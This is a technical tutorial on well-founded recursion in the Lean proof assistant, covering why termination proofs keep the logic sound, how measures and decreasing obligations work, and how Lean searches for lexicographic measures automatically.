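# Well-founded recursion in Lean: how termination is proved, what an unproved obligation costs, and how to reason about the resulting functions

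## Why does Lean demand a termination proof for a recursive function?

Lean is a functional programming language and a proof assistant, a system that checks every step of the mathematical proofs people write in it. A recursive function is one that calls itself in its own definition. Most programming languages allow any such function, even if it might never return. Lean accepts one into its logic only with a justification that the recursion is safe, which for most functions means a proof that they terminate on every input. Lean often constructs this proof automatically. When it can't, the programmer names a quantity and proves that it decreases at every recursive call. This technique is called well-founded recursion because it relies on a well-founded relation, meaning a relation, such as less-than on the natural numbers, that has no infinite descending chain.

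The demand has little to do with programs that hang. In Lean an endless recursion could prove false theorems.

### A proof that calls itself

In Lean a proposition is a type, and a proof of the proposition is a term of that type. For example, any term of the type `2 + 2 = 4` proves that statement. A proof of "for every natural number x, P holds of x" is a function that takes `x` and returns a proof of `P x`. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the right type. *The Type System*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, describes proof terms as sufficient evidence for a theorem, open to independent verification. The proposition `False` is a type with no terms, and from a term of `False` every other proposition would follow.

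Now consider this function, an example from the textbook chapter Theorem Proving in Lean 4's *Induction and Recursion*:

```lean
def unsound (x : Nat) : False :=
  unsound (x + 1)
```

A type checker for a language with recursion checks a function's body on the assumption that the function already has its declared type, and on that assumption `unsound (x + 1)` is a term of `False`. If Lean accepted the definition, `unsound 0` would be a proof of `False`. The call would never return, but that wouldn't matter, because a proof only needs the right type and nobody runs it to see whether it finishes. The Lean Language Reference's *Recursive Definitions* summarizes the fallacy as "proposition P is true because proposition P is true".

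The same thing can happen with ordinary data. `Empty` is a data type without values, and Lean's `nomatch` construct turns a value of `Empty` into a term of any type whatever, on the ground that there is no case to consider:

```lean
def spin (u : Unit) : Empty := spin u

theorem absurd_result : 2 = 3 := nomatch spin ()
```

Lean rejects `spin`, and the theorem falls with it.

A ban on recursion would stop all this, but it would also take away most of mathematics, because induction in Lean is recursion. Here is addition on the natural numbers, written afresh, with a proof that zero plus `n` is `n` (`.succ n` stands for n + 1):

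```lean
def add : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | a, .zero   => a
  | a, .succ b => .succ (add a b)

theorem zero_add : ∀ n, add .zero n = n
  | .zero   => rfl
  | .succ n => congrArg Nat.succ (zero_add n)
```

The last line proves the statement for `n + 1` by calling the theorem on `n`. That call is the induction hypothesis. The theorem calls itself just as `unsound` does, but it is a proof only because the call is on a smaller number, so the chain of calls reaches zero. Lean has to distinguish the two, and it can't do so from their types alone.

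### Who checks what

Lean's kernel is the small trusted program that checks every definition and proof against the rules of the logic. The elaborator, which is much larger, translates what the user writes into terms the kernel can check. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation*, the kernel has no termination checker, and its logic has recursors instead of recursive definitions and pattern matching. For example, the recursor of the natural numbers takes a value for 0 and a rule that leads from the value at k to the value at k + 1, and it yields a value for every number. Any use of a recursor that passes the type checker terminates.

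The elaborator must rewrite each recursive function into a term without recursion. It first produces a pre-definition, which is the elaborated function with its recursive calls still in place, and then replaces those calls. If the replacement succeeds, the resulting term is evidence of termination, since every function built from recursors terminates. The compiler generates code from the pre-definition, which still contains the recursive calls. When asked in 2024 whether all recursive definitions end up as recursors, Kyle Miller said yes and called this elaboration process the termination checking step, as far as compilation is concerned (Leach-Krouse and Miller, 2024). Lean therefore demands a termination proof because the elaborator needs it to construct the term it gives to the kernel.

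This division limits the damage a bug can do. If the elaborator wrongly judged a function to be safe, it would still have to produce a term, and the kernel would reject a bad one. But the kernel cannot check whether the term means what the programmer intended. For a program without a correctness proof, the user has to trust the elaborator to have produced the intended expression. Mario Carneiro includes this in a list of what users take on trust, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces.

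### Two kinds of equality, and two ways to skip a proof

The addition example also contains a distinction that matters for everything about well-founded recursion. Both of these statements are true:

```lean
example (m : Nat) : add m .zero = m := rfl
example (n : Nat) : add .zero n = n := zero_add n
```

The first is a definitional equality. The kernel accepts it by computation alone. It unfolds `add`, takes the first branch because the second argument is `.zero`, and gets `m`. The proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, the principle that a thing equals itself. The second is a propositional equality, a theorem with its own proof, which we apply by rewriting. The kernel can't establish it by computation alone, because `add` branches on its second argument, which here is the unknown `n`.

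The difference between definitional and propositional equality matters in practice because types in Lean can contain computations. The manual's type-system chapter defines a function `LengthList` that takes a type and a number and returns the type of tuples with that many entries. Lean accepts `("Hello", "there", ())` as a `LengthList String 2` because the tuple's type is definitionally equal to `LengthList String 2`. If the types were only propositionally equal, the programmer would have to invoke the equality by hand.

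Lean also has two ways to go on without a proof:

```lean
theorem wrong : 2 = 3 := sorry
axiom assumed : 2 = 3
```

`sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal, and Lean issues a warning where it occurs. An `axiom` is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. `sorry` itself relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, so the two lines are more similar than they look. Axioms have legitimate uses, and Lean supplies three that are known to be consistent, but The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false ones undermine the foundations of proofs, so Lean records which axioms each proof depends on. Both `sorry` and axioms can also be used in termination proofs. Lean accepts the function `unsound` from above if `decreasing_by sorry` is added underneath, and then lists `sorryAx` among the axioms it depends on.

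### Structural recursion

The easiest recursive functions to justify are those in which each call is on a strict sub-part of one argument. This is structural recursion, and Lean checks it from the syntax. The manual's example counts down from a number:

```lean
def countdown (n : Nat) : List Nat :=
  match n with
  | 0      => []
  | n' + 1 => n' :: countdown n'
```

`countdown 3` is the list 2, 1, 0. The second branch matches `n` against the pattern `n' + 1`, so `n'` is a piece of `n`, and the recursive call is on `n'`.

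A plain recursor gives only the result for the immediate predecessor, which is too little for a function such as `half`, where `half (n + 2)` is `half n + 1`. The Lean Language Reference describes how the elaborator solves this with course-of-values recursion. For an argument `n`, the elaborator uses the recursor to build a table of the function's results for all numbers below `n`. Each pattern match on `n` in the function's body reveals more of the table's structure. Once `n` has the form `n' + 2`, for example, the table has an entry for `n' + 1`, an entry for `n'`, and a remainder. The elaborator replaces each recursive call with the table entry for the call's argument. If there is no such entry, structural recursion on that parameter fails.

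Now take the same function with a test and a subtraction in place of the pattern match:

```lean
def countdown' (n : Nat) : List Nat :=
  if n == 0 then []
  else (n - 1) :: countdown' (n - 1)
```

It returns the same lists, but Lean reports that it "failed to eliminate recursive application". The definition doesn't pattern match on `n`, so no entry in the table becomes available, and `n - 1` is just the result of applying a function to `n`. The proof that `n - 1` is smaller than `n` depends on facts about subtraction and on the test, which rules out 0. Without the test the claim would be false, because Lean defines 0 - 1 as 0 on the natural numbers.

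The syntactic rule can look pedantic. With the pattern match restored, Lean accepts a call to `countdown (n' + 0)` but rejects one to `countdown (0 + n')`. As in the addition example, `n' + 0` is definitionally equal to `n'`, while `0 + n'` equals it only by a theorem, and the table lookup does not use theorems. A call on `xs.tail`, the list `xs` without its first element, fails in a similar way. The manual presents such rejections as a tradeoff for a fully automatic analysis.

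None of these rejections means that the function loops. When structural recursion fails and the author has not required it, Lean tries well-founded recursion, which can use facts about subtraction. The automatic proof also fails for `countdown'`, because the test `n == 0` is a Boolean computation and the automation does not derive `n - 1 < n` from it. If the test is the proposition `n = 0` instead, Lean accepts the function without further help.

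### Division by repeated subtraction

With `countdown'` one could simply go back to pattern matching. Division offers no such easy way out. The quotient of `n` by `k` is the number of times one can subtract `k` from `n`, and The Lean Language Reference defines it by a recursion equivalent to this one:

```lean
def div (n k : Nat) : Nat :=
  if k = 0 then 0
  else if n < k then 0
  else 1 + div (n - k) k
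termination_by n
```

When the function divides 7 by 2, its first argument takes the values 7, 5, 3 and 1, and the recursion stops at 1 because 1 is less than 2. The calls with 7, 5 and 3 each add 1, so the answer is 3. Each recursive call replaces `n` with `n - k`, and since `k` isn't known in advance, no fixed pattern can extract the smaller number from `n`.

The function still terminates. It reaches its recursive call only if `k` is not 0 and `k` is at most `n`. Under those conditions, `n - k` is smaller than `n` by at least 1, and a natural number can decrease only finitely many times. The line `termination_by n` specifies the quantity that decreases. The next section explains what Lean then requires at the recursive call.

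The argument uses the test for a zero divisor, and without that test it collapses. Take the first line of the body away and ask for `div n 0`. Zero is never greater than `n`, so the function calls `div (n - 0) 0`, which is `div n 0` again. A programmer sees an infinite loop. In the logic the trouble is worse, because a definition is also an equation, and this one would give

div n 0 = 1 + div n 0.

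No natural number equals its own successor, so `False` follows by simple arithmetic, even though `Nat` is not an empty type.

Lean has other ways to admit a recursive function, but each has a drawback. A function marked `partial` needs no termination proof as long as its return type has at least one value, but the logic treats it as an opaque constant, so if `div` were partial, one could not prove that `div 7 2` is 3. An `unsafe` function doesn't need to meet even that condition, but only other unsafe definitions can refer to it, so theorems cannot. The keyword `partial_fixpoint` keeps the defining equation as a theorem without a termination proof, but the function must either return the result of each recursive call unchanged or have a suitable monad, such as `Option`, as its return type. `div` meets neither condition because it adds 1 to the result and returns a plain number. A programmer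 can also add a fuel argument, a natural number that decreases by one at each call. This makes the recursion structural, but every caller must supply enough fuel, and the function must return something when the fuel runs out.

Well-founded recursion lets us keep `div` as written, gives it a value for every input, and makes its defining equation a theorem, though usually not a definitional equality.

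## What has to be proved at each recursive call?

The line `termination_by n` under `div` makes `n` the termination measure, and Lean requires a proof that this measure gets smaller at every recursive call. For `div`, the proof is one line of basic arithmetic. The measure doesn't have to be a number, and "smaller" can refer to any relation under which values can't keep getting smaller forever.

### Well-founded relations

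*Structural Induction Principles for Functional Programmers* (2013) defines a relation ≺ on a set A as well-founded if it has no infinite descending chain, meaning no function a from the natural numbers to A with a(i + 1) ≺ a(i) for every i. Less-than is well-founded on the natural numbers, because a chain that starts at 7 can take at most seven steps down, but not on the integers, because 0, −1, −2 and so on never ends. A well-founded relation need not be transitive. If i ≺ j holds exactly when j = i + 1 on the natural numbers, then 1 ≺ 2 and 2 ≺ 3 but not 1 ≺ 3, and there is still no infinite descending chain.

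If every recursive call is on a smaller value, an endless run of nested calls would form an infinite descending chain. A well-founded relation has none, so the function terminates.

Lean keeps these relations in a type class, its mechanism for associating standard operations with a type:

```lean
class WellFoundedRelation (α : Sort u) where
  rel : α → α → Prop
  wf  : WellFounded rel
```

An instance of the class for a type α consists of a relation `rel` and a proof `wf` that the relation is well-founded. Because `wf` already rules out infinite decreasing chains, someone who chooses a measure with values in α only has to prove that each recursive call makes the measure smaller under `rel`.

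For natural numbers the relation is less-than. Pairs have the lexicographic order, in which (a₁, b₁) ≺ (a₂, b₂) if a₁ ≺ a₂, or if a₁ = a₂ and b₁ ≺ b₂. So (1, 1000000) is smaller than (2, 0). This order is well-founded even though the second number can jump up by any amount when the first one drops, because the first can drop only finitely often, and between drops the second can only go down. The chain therefore ends, though we can't say in advance how long it will be. If the measure is a natural number, it limits how deeply the recursive calls can nest. *Recursive definitions in Lean*, a 2024 post on the Lean project's blog, describes it as an upper limit on how often the function will make recursive calls, but a function with two recursive calls in its body can make far more calls in total.

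For most other types, Lean compares values by size. It derives a function `sizeOf` for every inductive type, meaning a type such as lists or trees whose values are all built from a fixed set of constructors. The size of a value is 1 plus the sizes of its outermost constructor's arguments, and x₁ ≺ x₂ means `sizeOf x₁ < sizeOf x₂`.

Types without a useful size, such as function types, get a default that returns 0 for every value. The Lean Language Reference shows what happens if someone uses a function as the measure:

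```lean
def fooInst (b : Bool → Bool) : Unit :=
  fooInst (b ∘ b)
termination_by b
```

Lean requires a proof of `sizeOf (b ∘ b) < sizeOf b`, which simplifies to `0 < 0`. This function does loop, but the measure would be just as useless for a function that terminates.

The `WellFoundedRelation` type class is now also used outside recursive functions. Since Lean 4.34.0, the termination measure of a verified `while` loop can have any type with an instance of this class (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.34.0*, release notes for September 2026).

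### Writing the measure

The `termination_by` clause comes after the function's body. The measure can be a parameter, a tuple of parameters, or any expression whose type has a `WellFoundedRelation` instance. If the function's signature leaves parameters unnamed, which is common in definitions by pattern matching, the clause names them before an arrow, as in `termination_by x y => (x, y)`. The variant `termination_by structural n` requires structural recursion on `n`, which must be a parameter. If there is no clause, Lean searches for a justification itself, as the next section explains.

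Here is a function, adapted from the blog post, in which no parameter gets smaller. It tries `f` on `start`, then on the next number, and gives up after `stop`:

```lean
def search {α : Type} (f : Nat → Option α)
    (start stop : Nat) : Option α :=
  match f start with
  | some x => some x
  | none   =>
    if start < stop then search f (start + 1) stop
    else none
termination_by stop - start
```

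The parameters `f` and `stop` stay the same and `start` grows, but the distance between `start` and `stop` shrinks. It is easy to choose the wrong measure. In *termination_by* (Rossel, 2021), a discussion thread among Lean users, Anders Christiansen Sørby had used the counter itself as the measure for a function that counted up to a maximum. Sebastian Ullrich told him to use the maximum minus the counter.

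### The obligation for division

Suppose a function has parameters p₁, p₂, … and measure g, and somewhere in its body it calls itself with arguments a₁, a₂, …. The termination obligation for that call is

g a₁ a₂ … ≺ g p₁ p₂ …

Each recursive call in the function's text has one obligation. The proof can use the call's local context, meaning the variables and hypotheses available at that point in the code.

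For `div`, the measure g takes two parameters and returns the first. The recursive call is `div (n - k) k`, so the measure of the arguments is `n - k`, and the measure of the parameters is `n`. The program reaches the call only after the tests `k = 0` and `n < k` have both failed, and Lean adds both failures to the context. It displays the obligation like this:

```
n k : Nat
h✝¹ : ¬k = 0
h✝ : ¬n < k
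⊢ n - k < n
```

The statement after `⊢` is the goal, which we may prove using the lines above it. A dagger marks a name that Lean generated and that the user can't refer to directly.

The first hypothesis gives k ≥ 1 and the second gives k ≤ n, so subtracting k makes n smaller. In Lean, the proof is `decreasing_by omega`, written on the line below the `termination_by` clause, where `omega` is an automatic procedure for linear arithmetic. Lean would also find this proof if this line were omitted.

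Both hypotheses are necessary. If we delete the test `n < k`, the goal is false for `n = 0`, because `0 - k` is 0 on the natural numbers. The function would then loop, since `div 0 3` would call `div 0 3`. If we instead delete the test for a zero divisor, only `¬n < k` remains in the context. For `k = 0` this hypothesis holds and the goal becomes `n < n`, which is unprovable. Lean therefore rejects the definition, which would otherwise imply the contradictory equation `div n 0 = 1 + div n 0`.

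Lean hasn't always rejected obviously bad functions. In the same thread, Siddhartha Gadgil reported in January 2022 that Lean had accepted a function `bad` that calls itself on `n + 1`, with `n` as its measure. He was running a version from the previous October. After he updated, Lean rejected the definition, and Henrik Böving reported that the error was the unsolved goal `x + 1 < x`.

Older tutorials also show goals that are much harder to read than the one above. The Lean community's *The equation compiler and WellFoundedRelation* uses Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor, which replaces the pair m, n with n % m, m, where n % m is the remainder of n divided by m. Before simplification, its obligation has the form `(invImage …).1 ⟨n % m, m⟩ ⟨m, n⟩`. This is the general form again. The first bundle holds the call's arguments, the second holds the parameters, and the part after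 `invImage` contains the measure. With `m` as the measure, the obligation means `n % m < m`. The guide says to simplify it with `simp_wf`, a tactic (a command that carries out steps of a proof). According to Verified zkEVM's *Init.WFTactics*, a copy of Lean's documentation, Lean has done this simplification automatically since version 4.12, so the command should no longer be necessary.

### Two calls, three calls

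A function for the Fibonacci numbers calls itself twice, so there are two obligations:

```lean
def fib (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n < 2 then n
  else fib (n - 1) + fib (n - 2)
termination_by n
```

We have to prove `n - 1 < n` and `n - 2 < n`, each with the hypothesis `¬n < 2`. The hypothesis means that n is at least 2, so both subtractions make it smaller. Without the hypothesis both goals are false for n = 0.

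With patterns in place of the test, the goals look different:

```lean
def fib' : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | 1     => 1
  | n + 2 => fib' (n + 1) + fib' n
termination_by x => x
```

Here `x` stands for the whole argument of the function. In the last branch we know the argument has the form `n + 2`, so Lean puts `n + 2` in its place, and the obligations are `n + 1 < n + 2` and `n < n + 2`. They need no hypothesis at all. (`fib'` would also pass as structural recursion. The clause makes Lean use well-founded recursion anyway.)

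The Ackermann function is the standard example of a function that needs a pair:

```lean
def ack : Nat → Nat → Nat
  | 0,     y     => y + 1                  -- no recursive call
  | x + 1, 0     => ack x 1                -- one call
  | x + 1, y + 1 => ack x (ack (x + 1) y)  -- an outer and an inner call
termination_by x y => (x, y)
```

Neither parameter works alone. The first stays at `x + 1` in the inner call of the last line, and the second goes from 0 up to 1 in the line above. Their sum fails too, because the outer call of the last line can have an enormous second argument. The pair works. The three obligations, in lexicographic order, are

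```
(x, 1)              ≺  (x + 1, 0)
(x + 1, y)          ≺  (x + 1, y + 1)
(x, ack (x + 1) y)  ≺  (x + 1, y + 1)
```

In the first and third obligations, the first component decreases from `x + 1` to `x`, so the second component is irrelevant. In the second obligation, the first components are equal and the second component decreases.

The components of a pair can also be calculated values. The Lean community's guide quotes an example from the mathematics library Mathlib, a recursion on two lists for generating permutations. The first component of its measure is the combined length of the two lists, and the second is the length of the first list. One recursive call moves an element from the first list to the second, which leaves the combined length unchanged and shortens the first list. The other call replaces the first list with the second and makes the second empty. This reduces the combined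 length because the first list had at least one element.

The last obligation for `ack` contains `ack (x + 1) y`, which is a value of the function we are still defining. Lean can't calculate it yet. As the manual's goals for a variant of Ackermann show, Lean puts an unknown function there, one that accepts only smaller arguments and returns some natural number. A termination proof therefore can't use any fact about the function's own results. That does no harm to `ack`, but it stops this function:

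```lean
def nest : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | n + 1 => nest (nest n)
termination_by n => n
```

`nest` always terminates and returns 0. But the obligation for the outer call is to prove that the value of `nest n` is less than `n + 1`, which can't be proved for an unknown function. One solution is to have `nest` return its result together with a proof that the result is at most the argument. The bound is then part of the unknown function's type, so the termination proof can use it.

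A function can terminate even if one of its termination obligations is unprovable. The measure may be wrong, or the context may lack a true fact that the proof needs.

### Where the hypotheses come from

The programmer can add facts to the context by writing a dependent `if`, `if h : c then … else …`, which gives the first branch a proof of `c` and the second a proof of its negation, both named `h`. An ordinary `if` gives its branches no such proof. The obligations for `div` and `fib` had the hypotheses even though neither function contains an `h`, because Lean preprocesses the function's body before it works out the obligations and replaces each ordinary `if` with a dependent one.

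`search` relies on this too. Its obligation is `stop - (start + 1) < stop - start`, which would be false if `start` were past `stop`, because both sides would be 0. The test in the code rules this out by supplying `start < stop`.

With `match`, Lean refines the goal only if the code matches directly on a parameter, as in `fib'`. The manual has a version of `half` that matches on `some n` instead of `n`, so in the branch for `some (n' + 2)`, nothing in the goal connects `n'` to `n`. The programmer has to write `match h : some n with` to get the missing equation as `h`.

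A `have` expression states a fact and proves it on the spot. Euclid's algorithm needs one, or an explicit termination proof, because the guide found that Lean did not prove `n % m < m` unaided:

```lean
def gcd (m n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if h : m = 0 then n
  else
    have : n % m < m :=
      Nat.mod_lt n (Nat.pos_of_ne_zero h)
    gcd (n % m) m
termination_by m
```

The fact is in the context only for the termination proof, and the function doesn't use it to calculate anything. The Lean community's guide warns that such a `have` can make it harder to reason with the function's equations later, so it may be better to put the fact in a separate `decreasing_by` proof.

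### Recursive calls inside `map`

A harder case arises when the recursive call isn't a direct call at all. Take trees in which each node has a value and a list of subtrees, and a function that applies `f` to every value:

```lean
inductive Tree (α : Type) where
  | node : α → List (Tree α) → Tree α

def Tree.map {α β : Type} (f : α → β) : Tree α → Tree β
  | .node v ts => .node (f v) (ts.map fun t => Tree.map f t)
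termination_by t => t
```

`Tree.map` passes itself to `List.map`, which applies it to each subtree. Before 2025 Lean rejected this, with the following goal:

```
v : α
ts : List (Tree α)
t : Tree α
⊢ sizeOf t < 1 + sizeOf ts
```

The right-hand side is the size of the whole node. `List.map` applies its function only to elements of the list, so `t` must be one of the trees in `ts`, but the context doesn't contain that fact. Without it, `t` could be any tree, including one bigger than the node, so the goal is unprovable.

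The remedy was the library function `attach`, which pairs each element of a list with a proof that it belongs to the list. The programmer wrote `ts.attach.map fun ⟨t, h⟩ => Tree.map f t`, which added `h : t ∈ ts` to the context. The size of a list includes the sizes of its elements, so `t` is smaller than `ts`, and `ts` is smaller than the node. The function's body doesn't use `h`, so the code is puzzling to anyone who doesn't know that the termination proof needs it.

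Since Lean 4.18.0 this happens automatically, so the definition of `Tree.map` above now works as written. Breitner (2025) describes his implementation in *Extrinsic termination proofs for well-founded recursion in Lean* and calls the change much more ambitious than the rewriting of `if`, partly because the old and new terms are not definitionally equal.

The automatic version proceeds in steps, which Lean's module documentation sets out. Lean first wraps each of the function's parameters in `wfParam`, a label that doesn't change the value. When the code matches on a labelled parameter, the label moves to the variables in the pattern, so in our example `ts` gets one. Then Lean applies a set of rewrite rules called `wf_preprocess`. Two of them deal with `List.map`, and if we write g for the function under the `map`, their effect is

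```
(wfParam ts).map g
  = ts.attach.unattach.map g
  = ts.attach.map (fun ⟨t, h⟩ => g (wfParam t))
```

where `unattach` discards the membership proofs again. Finally Lean removes any labels that are left. The detour through `unattach` looks pointless here, but it helps with chains such as `(xs.reverse.filter p).map g`. The `attach` goes onto `xs` itself, so the context gains the simple fact `x ∈ xs` and not a statement about a reversed and filtered list. The new label on `t` makes the process work again if g contains another `map` over a part of `t`.

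These rules apply to particular functions. The manual demonstrates the point with a contrived example, rewritten here with other names:

```lean
def total (k : Nat) (ys : List Nat) : Nat :=
  (ys.map fun y => total y []).sum
termination_by ys
```

The obligation is `sizeOf [] < sizeOf ys`. This is false if `ys` is empty, but the context also contains `y ∈ ys`, and an empty list has no elements. If `total` instead uses an exact copy of `List.map`, defined by `List.myMap := @List.map`, the goal is the same, but the context no longer contains `y ∈ ys` because no rule mentions `myMap`. Without that hypothesis, nothing rules out an empty `ys`, so the proof fails.

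Users can write their own rewrite rules for new container types. The manual does this for `Pair`, a container with exactly two elements. It defines membership in a pair, proves that a member is smaller than the pair, defines `attach` and `unattach`, and states the two rewrite rules as theorems with the attribute `wf_preprocess`. Users can also skip the rules and write `attach` by hand, as everyone once did for lists. The rules need some care because they affect only the logical definition, so a badly chosen one can make Lean accept a function whose compiled code never stops. Lean has similar support for `for` loops, where the loop variable comes with a proof that it lies in the loop's range. `set_option wf.preprocess false` turns preprocessing off, and the option `trace.Elab.definition.wf` displays its result.

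Isabelle, another proof assistant, does not need this machinery. Breitner explains that Isabelle treats termination as a separate condition, which requires the body to call the function only on smaller arguments. Supporting `map` takes only one lemma, that two functions which agree on the elements of a list give the same result when mapped over it. In Lean, each recursive call takes its termination proof as an extra argument, so the necessary facts must be available at the call. Breitner worked out an Isabelle-like construction for Lean but dropped it because it would have made it hard to generate functional induction principles, the induction rules Lean derives from recursive functions.

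### Functions that call each other

Two functions are mutually recursive if each calls the other. In Lean they go into a `mutual` block, and if one function in the block has a `termination_by` clause, all of them need one. When `f` calls `g`, the obligation is to prove that the measure of `g` at the call's arguments is smaller than the measure of `f` at its own parameters. Lean requires both measures to have the same type so that they can be compared.

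A complication arises when one function passes its argument to the other unchanged:

```lean
mutual
  def f : Nat → Nat
    | 0     => 0
    | n + 1 => g n
  termination_by n => (n, 0)

  def g (n : Nat) : Nat := f n + 1
  termination_by (n, 1)
end
```

With `n` as the measure for both functions, the call from `g` to `f` would require `n < n`, which is false. The second component of the pair avoids this by ranking `f` below `g`. The call from `g` to `f` then requires (n, 0) ≺ (n, 1), which holds because the second component decreases. The call from `f` to `g` requires (n, 1) ≺ (n + 1, 0), which holds because the first component decreases, even though the second increases. Plain numbers would also work, with 2n for `f` and 2n + 1 for `g`.

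The ranking can't prove termination when two functions call each other with the same argument. If `f` also called `g` on an unchanged `n`, `f` would have to rank both below and above `g`.

Local helper functions, defined with `let rec` or `where`, follow the same rules. Lean lifts them out of the containing function, turns any outside variables they use into extra parameters, and treats them as separate definitions in a mutual block. It then works out which functions call each other and handles each such group separately. A helper that calls only itself therefore needs its own measure, which can have a different type from the surrounding function's measure.

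## How does Lean find the measure and the proofs, and what is left to the user?

If a recursive function has neither a `termination_by` nor a `decreasing_by` clause, Lean looks for the measure and the proofs itself, using a short list of candidate measures and a fixed set of proof tactics. These are enough for `div`, `fib`, `ack` and `search` from the previous section, so the programmer could delete their clauses. The programmer has to supply the measure when the right one isn't among the candidates, and the proof when an obligation is true but the tactics can't prove it.

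### The candidate measures

Lean first tries structural recursion on each parameter in turn and stops at the first one that works. Writing `termination_by?` under a function makes Lean display the clause it inferred and offer to insert it into the file. For the pattern-matching version of `half`, the clause is `termination_by structural x => x`.

If no parameter works, Lean tries well-founded recursion and collects what The Lean Language Reference calls basic termination measures, which are all natural numbers. The size of each parameter is a basic measure, provided its type has a useful size. If a hypothesis available at a recursive call has the form `e₁ < e₂` or `e₁ ≤ e₂`, where both sides are natural numbers that depend only on the function's parameters, Lean also adds the difference `e₂ - e₁`. In `search`, the recursive call comes after the test `start < stop`, so Lean adds `stop - start`,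 the same measure we wrote by hand.

For mutually recursive functions, Lean adds measures that are 1 for one of the functions and 0 for the others. With these it finds the pair `(n, 0)` for `f` and `(n, 1)` for `g`, the functions that passed `n` back and forth.

Lean then looks for a basic measure, or a tuple of them in lexicographic order, that decreases at every recursive call. It doesn't try sums or products of parameters.

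### Choosing a tuple from a table

Lean's search for a tuple of measures follows the method in *Finding Lexicographic Orders for Termination Proofs in Isabelle/HOL* (Bulwahn, Krauss and Nipkow, 2007), which avoids trying every tuple. Nine measures have 362,880 possible orders, and the paper gives an example function with nine parameters. HOL4 and HOL Light, two proof assistants that tried all the orders, couldn't prove within a reasonable time that it terminates. The paper's method took less than a second.

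The method builds a table with a row for each recursive call and a column for each basic measure. According to Lean's module documentation, Lean first checks whether the measure stays the same at the call (`=`), then tries to prove that it decreases (`<`), and then that it at least doesn't increase (`≤`). If everything fails, the entry is `?`. For the Ackermann function the complete table would be:

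```
                                  x  y
1) ack x 1                        <  ?
2) ack (x + 1) y                  =  <
3) ack x (ack (x + 1) y)          <  ?
```

Lean picks a column that has at least one `<` and no `?`, and makes it the first component of the tuple. It removes the rows in which that column has `<`, because those calls are settled, and removes the column too. It then repeats this with the remaining rows and columns for the next component, until no rows are left.

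For `ack`, column `x` must come first because column `y` contains question marks. Column `x` has `<` for calls 1 and 3, and column `y` has `<` for the remaining call, so the tuple is `(x, y)`.

The search never has to undo a choice, because putting a usable column in front of a tuple that works for the remaining rows gives another tuple that works. If the new measure decreases at a call, that call is settled. At all other calls it doesn't increase, so the old tuple still decides them. Lean therefore needs to examine each entry at most once, and it fills the table lazily to avoid running tactics whose results wouldn't matter.

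Mutual recursion makes the search harder because each function can have its own measure. Bulwahn and colleagues proved that choosing a combination of measures is then NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. Lean limits the number of combinations it tries.

In Isabelle, the method found orders for 87% of the existing recursive definitions that didn't use primitive recursion, the simplest kind of structural recursion. The failures included functions that count up to a bound. The differences that Lean tries as measures are meant for this case, and its documentation credits them to Manolios and Vroon's *Termination Analysis with Calling Context Graphs* (2006).

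Manolios and Vroon worked on ACL2, another theorem prover. Their analysis records each call together with the conditions under which the program reaches it, and then studies which calls can follow each other. It proved termination for over 98% of more than 10,000 functions in ACL2's regression suite. One shouldn't compare this with the 87%, which leaves out the easiest functions. Lean has also adopted only a small part of their analysis. Here is an example from their paper, rewritten in Lean, that falls outside that part:

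```lean
def halve (x : Nat) : Nat :=
  if x ≤ 1 then 0
  else if x % 2 = 1 then halve (x + 1)
  else 1 + halve (x / 2)
```

Starting from 7, the argument takes the values 7, 8, 4, 2, 1. It increases at odd numbers, so the column for `x` contains a `?`. Manolios and Vroon merge consecutive calls into a single step, which here takes an odd `x` to `(x + 1) / 2`, a smaller number. Lean checks each call separately, so the programmer has to find a measure that decreases every time. The measure 2x − 1 for odd `x` and `x` for even `x` works, and its values in the example are 13, 8, 4, 2, 1.

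### Reading a failure table

When the search fails, Lean prints the table. Here is an example from The Lean Language Reference, with the names changed:

```lean
def q : (a b c : Nat) → Nat
  | a+1, b+1, c+1 =>
    [ q (a+1) (b+1) (c+1),
      q (a+1) (b-1) (c),
      q (a)   (b+1) (c) ].sum
  | _, _, _ => 0
decreasing_by all_goals decreasing_tactic
```

The last line only stops Lean from trying structural recursion, which keeps the message short. The message contains this table:

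```
           a b c
1) 32:6-25 = = =
2) 33:6-23 = < _
3) 34:6-23 < _ _
```

The numbers after the parenthesis give the position of each call, so `32:6-25` means line 32, columns 6 to 25.

- Call 1 has `=` in every column because it passes on all three arguments unchanged.
- Call 2 leaves `a` unchanged and reduces `b` from `b+1` to `b-1`. The underscore means that Lean didn't examine `c`.
- Call 3 reduces `a`, and Lean didn't examine the other two.

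Lean could use column `a` for call 3 and column `b` for call 2, but no column works for call 1, because the function really loops there. The programmer has to change that call.

A question mark in the table doesn't show why the search failed. Bulwahn and colleagues give three possible reasons: the function may not terminate, it may need a more complicated measure, or the required facts may be true but too hard to prove automatically. The manual suggests writing the expected measure in a `termination_by` clause, because Lean then displays the goal it couldn't prove.

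Even a successful search can give an odd answer. Here is the manual's binary search, again with other names. It looks for `key` in a sorted array between positions `i` and `j`:

```lean
def locate (key : Int) (a : Array Int) : Option Nat :=
  loop 0 a.size
where
  loop (i j : Nat) (hj : j ≤ a.size := by omega) :=
    if h : i < j then
      let m := (i + j) / 2
      let v := a[m]
      if key = v then some m
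      else if key < v then loop i m
      else loop (m + 1) j
    else none
  termination_by?
```

Lean suggests `termination_by (j, j - i)`. The difference `j - i` comes from the hypothesis `h` and is the length of the range still to be searched. It decreases at both calls, so it would be enough on its own. Column `j` is also usable, since `loop i m` reduces `j` and `loop (m + 1) j` leaves it unchanged. Lean picks an arbitrary measure that works and doesn't look for the shortest. Bulwahn and colleagues made the same choice, after showing that finding the shortest tuple is NP-hard. The extra `j` is harmless, though anyone who keeps the suggested clause in the file may want to delete `j` from it.

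### The default proof tactics

The obligations need proofs whether Lean or the programmer chose the measure. Without a `decreasing_by` clause, Lean runs `decreasing_tactic` on each obligation separately.

This tactic mainly deals with tuples. If the first components of two pairs are definitionally equal, it applies the theorem `Prod.Lex.right`, which leaves the goal that the second component decreases. Otherwise it applies `Prod.Lex.left`, which leaves the goal that the first component decreases. It then calls `decreasing_trivial`, which tries the following:

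- `simp_arith`, which simplifies arithmetic statements
- `assumption`, which looks for the goal among the hypotheses
- `Nat.pred_lt`, `Nat.pred_lt_of_lt` and `Nat.sub_succ_lt_self`, three library theorems about common subtractions
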